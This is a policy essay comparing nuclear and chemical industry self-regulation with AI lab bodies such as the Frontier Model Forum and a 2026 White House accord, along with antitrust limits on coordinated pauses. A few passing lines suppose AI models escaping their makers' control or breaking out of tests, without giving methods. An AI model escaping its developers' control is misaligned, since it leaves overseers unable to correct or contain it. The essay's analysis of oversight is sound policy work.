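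The finding may not reflect the programme's effect, because members chose to join. They might have improved slowly anyway if cleaning up was especially difficult for them. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for this in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), and their result was just as bad for the programme. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%.

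But in a companion study, *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), the same two economists estimated that membership cut accidents by more than two-thirds. Both estimates rely on a similar correction for which companies chose to join, so neither is certain. If both are right, a plausible explanation is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and makes the news, while a legal release of chemicals does slow harm, mostly to the neighbours. An association of AI labs might likewise do more to stop a model from escaping its maker's control than to prevent harm that is hard to trace.

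The association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, later made the programme stricter. From 2005 its members had to have outside auditors certify their management systems instead of vouching for themselves. However, these auditors check that a company sets goals and reviews them, not that its pollution has fallen. King and Lenox's data end in 1996, so their finding doesn't cover the stricter version.

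### What the nuclear companies had in common

Some of INPO's advantages came from good design, and the chemical companies could have copied them. Others came from the electricity business.

The presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill looked at whether oil companies could set up something similar. According to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*, the commission thought that an industry's reputation, and perhaps its survival, depends on its worst performers. But it saw a difficulty in copying the American nuclear industry, where only 26 companies ran reactors, at 66 sites, so INPO could inspect all of them and their chief executives could fit in one room.

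The commission also doubted that an industry's lobbyist can be trusted to write its safety standards. Safety+Health's *Government, industry unprepared for risks* summarises the commission's criticism of the American Petroleum Institute, which had fought for years against kinds of regulation that other countries used. INPO leaves lobbying to a separate body, whereas the oil industry put the safety centre it created in 2011 inside the Petroleum Institute.

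INPO has close ties to its regulator, the NRC. Ho Nieh spent more than 19 years at the NRC, then joined a nuclear operator, which lent him to INPO, according to the American Nuclear Society's *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*. By March 2026 he was chairman of the NRC and appeared on a panel with INPO's chief executive. Such careers spread expertise, but they give regulators reasons to go easy on former colleagues.

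Most nuclear companies were also local monopolies for INPO's first two decades, an advantage AI labs lack. A company in Ohio could tell one in Georgia about its worst mistakes without losing a customer, and its state regulator would usually let it pass the cost of fixing them on to customers. OpenAI and Anthropic sell to the same buyers, so if OpenAI showed Anthropic's chief executive a frank list of its weaknesses, he could use it to win contracts.

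### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. With six members, it is small enough for each to notice what the others do. The Forum runs a fund for independent safety research. In March 2025 its members signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in their models and the threats they face. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, welcomes this work but notes that the public knows very little about how the sharing works.

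If it works, it does part of what INPO does, by making sure that labs hear about each other's near misses. But the Forum doesn't send teams to inspect its members, and it doesn't rate them or penalise those that fall behind. Its members' scores on the 2025 transparency index show no sign of a common standard raising any member's transparency. xAI also hasn't joined the Forum.

### The White House Accord

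xAI did sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, together with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI. Amazon and Microsoft, which belong to the Forum, did not. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers of controls and audits:

1. The company monitors its models during training and use, especially for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and chemistry, and makes sure that they don't break into other systems.
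2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the whole arrangement and receives the reports.

According to the accord's text, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the companies will also meet to set standards and best practices, and it may make sense to turn the steps into law later. The accord has no penalties and, as Gan points out, no limit on speed.

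The third layer resembles an INPO inspection, except that the auditor's report goes to the board of the company that hired the auditor. The other five chief executives don't see it, and the company doesn't have to publish it. The accord also names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so the results might not be comparable even if the executives exchanged them. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors and considers this a giant loophole. The question is fair, though her firm sells accredited AI audits and she would profit from stricter rules on who may do them.

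| | INPO | Responsible Care in the 1990s | Frontier Model Forum | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 26 companies in 2011 | Nearly 200 companies | 6 companies | 6 companies |
| Who inspects | INPO, with staff from rival plants | The company itself | Nobody | An auditor the company hires |
| Who sees the result | Fellow chief executives and the NRC | The association | No result to see | The company's own board |
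| Cost of a bad result | Embarrassment, higher premiums, attention from the NRC | None in practice | None | None |

On this comparison, the accord is closer to Responsible Care after 2005 than to INPO. It requires an outside check, which Responsible Care lacked for its first 17 years, but it gives nobody outside the company a way to act on the results.

For two months the accord had no deadlines. Officials and the six companies agreed on some at a meeting on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor, and announce how it will monitor its models. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for its internal controls, and will "aim to" have held the first meeting of its board committee. Anthropic and OpenAI had already let in outside evaluators,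 so the December deadline is mainly a test of whether the other four will comply.

The January standards could matter more. If each company writes its own, Meta's and Anthropic's will be as hard to compare as their safety frameworks are. If the accord had a shared set, auditors could measure all six companies against it, as INPO's inspectors measured nuclear plants against its written objectives.

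The accord also lacks a regulator like the NRC. No American agency licenses frontier models or can order a lab to stop running one because the lab manages safety poorly. California's $1 million fine wouldn't frighten a company the way the Peach Bottom shutdown did. The labs also have no mutual insurer that could charge a careless member higher premiums.

Shared reputation may also be a weaker incentive for labs. Anthropic warned investors that one lab's accident could bring a backlash against them all, but frightened customers can also switch to another lab, whereas a household near Three Mile Island couldn't buy its power from a safer reactor. A lab that expects to win customers from a rival's accident has less reason to help prevent it.

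### What antitrust law allows

When competitors meet to agree on standards, they risk breaking the law. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output as illegal "per se", so companies can't defend them by arguing that they did some good. Courts judge most other agreements by a "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Both the government and customers can sue, and customers can collect three times their losses.

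Felstead expects most joint safety work, such as testing each other's models or sharing incident reports, to pass antitrust review under the rule of reason. OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own tests on each other's public models in 2025. An agreement to pause development is much riskier, because a court could see it as a limit on output.

A safety motive does not excuse an agreement to limit competition. The National Society of Professional Engineers once forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978. Congress had already decided that competition is good for the public, so the engineers could not defend a restraint by claiming that competition was unsafe. A lab that defended an agreement to slow down by saying that racing is dangerous would be making nearly the same argument. One of the experts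 consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cites this case as a reason why courts and agencies may be unable to weigh safety against lost competition at all.

In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed that labs pause when any of them finds a dangerous capability in a model. Felstead works through four ways to arrange this:

- **Each lab decides alone.** Public pressure may push it to pause, but there is no agreement, so there is little legal risk.
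- **The labs sign a contract to pause.** This is the most dangerous version, because they have agreed to produce less.
- **All the labs hire the same auditor.** Each promises to pause if the auditor finds a problem, even in a rival's model. A court may see this as the same contract with an extra party, though objective tests would help the labs argue for the rule of reason.
- **A law requires the pause.** A lab that obeys it isn't breaking antitrust law.

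Anthropic's six-week delay belongs to the first kind. Amodei's call on 12 September for "coordinated pacing", which the heads of rival labs publicly endorsed, is a harder case. Six days later, AI subscribers filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the company that runs xAI. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs accept that AI may be dangerous but claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow it down. Several executives can support the same idea without making an agreement, and OpenAI's agents and Anthropic's models have continued to advance since. But the suit shows how quickly plaintiffs can use a public call for restraint as evidence in court.

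### Does safety work need an exemption?

Amodei wrote that the government would have to issue a "narrow waiver" for some safety conversations. Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broader exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said his "alarm bells go off" when companies ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption, because regulation keeps newcomers out and an exemption lets incumbents stop competing. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller Canadian lab Cohere, makes a similar complaint in The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. OpenAI's Chris Lehane said his company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for weeks and saw no need for an exemption.

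Both sides have a point, since they are mostly talking about different things. Labs can already discuss how to stop a model from breaking out of a test, and Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for such work than the debate suggests. But labs would risk violating antitrust law if they agreed on when to release their next models.

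Guidance from the agencies could clarify the boundary, which is what most of the Chamber's experts wanted. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC announced that companies could generally share technical information about cyberattacks. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* considers that statement a useful model, but notes that it doesn't settle whether labs may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. The agencies also had broader guidelines on cooperation between competitors from 2000 until they withdrew them in December 2024.

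A lab can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether the department would sue. *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One* (Lent and Schwartz, 2026) reports that the department relaunched this service in July 2026 and a month later withdrew a letter it had given a company in 1987. Even if the department let a favourable letter stand, customers could still sue.

A 1993 law gives firmer protection to joint research and to bodies that write technical standards. Courts must judge these groups by the rule of reason, and groups that notify the government in advance can limit any damages they pay to the actual loss, rather than triple that amount. But the law excludes agreements that restrict how members market or supply their products, so Felstead doubts it would cover a pause. He suggests a narrow amendment for pauses that are temporary, open to review, and tied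 to a specific danger.

### Keeping standards apart from output

In practice, labs should agree on how to test and protect a model, but each should decide alone whether and when to sell it. The table applies this to some things an association might do.

| Subject | Probably acceptable | Risky |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | All the labs use the same test for help with biological weapons | No lab releases a model until every lab's model has passed |
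| Incidents | A lab explains how its model escaped and how to prevent it | A lab tells rivals how long the incident will delay its next release |
| Audits | The auditor reports to each lab on its own models | One lab's failure obliges the others to pause |
| Cost of safeguards | The labs share a design for a better filter | The labs agree to charge more to pay for filters |

Even the middle column carries some risk, because companies can use a safety standard to shut out a competitor. In the early 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a meeting of the National Fire Protection Association with people recruited to vote against plastic conduit, which the steel makers said was a fire hazard. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that a plastics company they had harmed could sue. If six large labs wrote a standard that only a company of their size could meet, a smaller lab such as Cohere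 would have a similar grievance. The large labs could reduce this risk by letting smaller labs and outside experts help write the standard.

INPO could work within limits like these because it never asked companies to agree to generate less electricity. It criticised how they ran their plants, and when a plant had to stop, the NRC ordered it to. An association of AI labs could criticise how its members operate under existing law. Ordering labs to stop needs a government, because labs that agreed to stop together would have to defend themselves in court with an argument that failed when the engineers made it.
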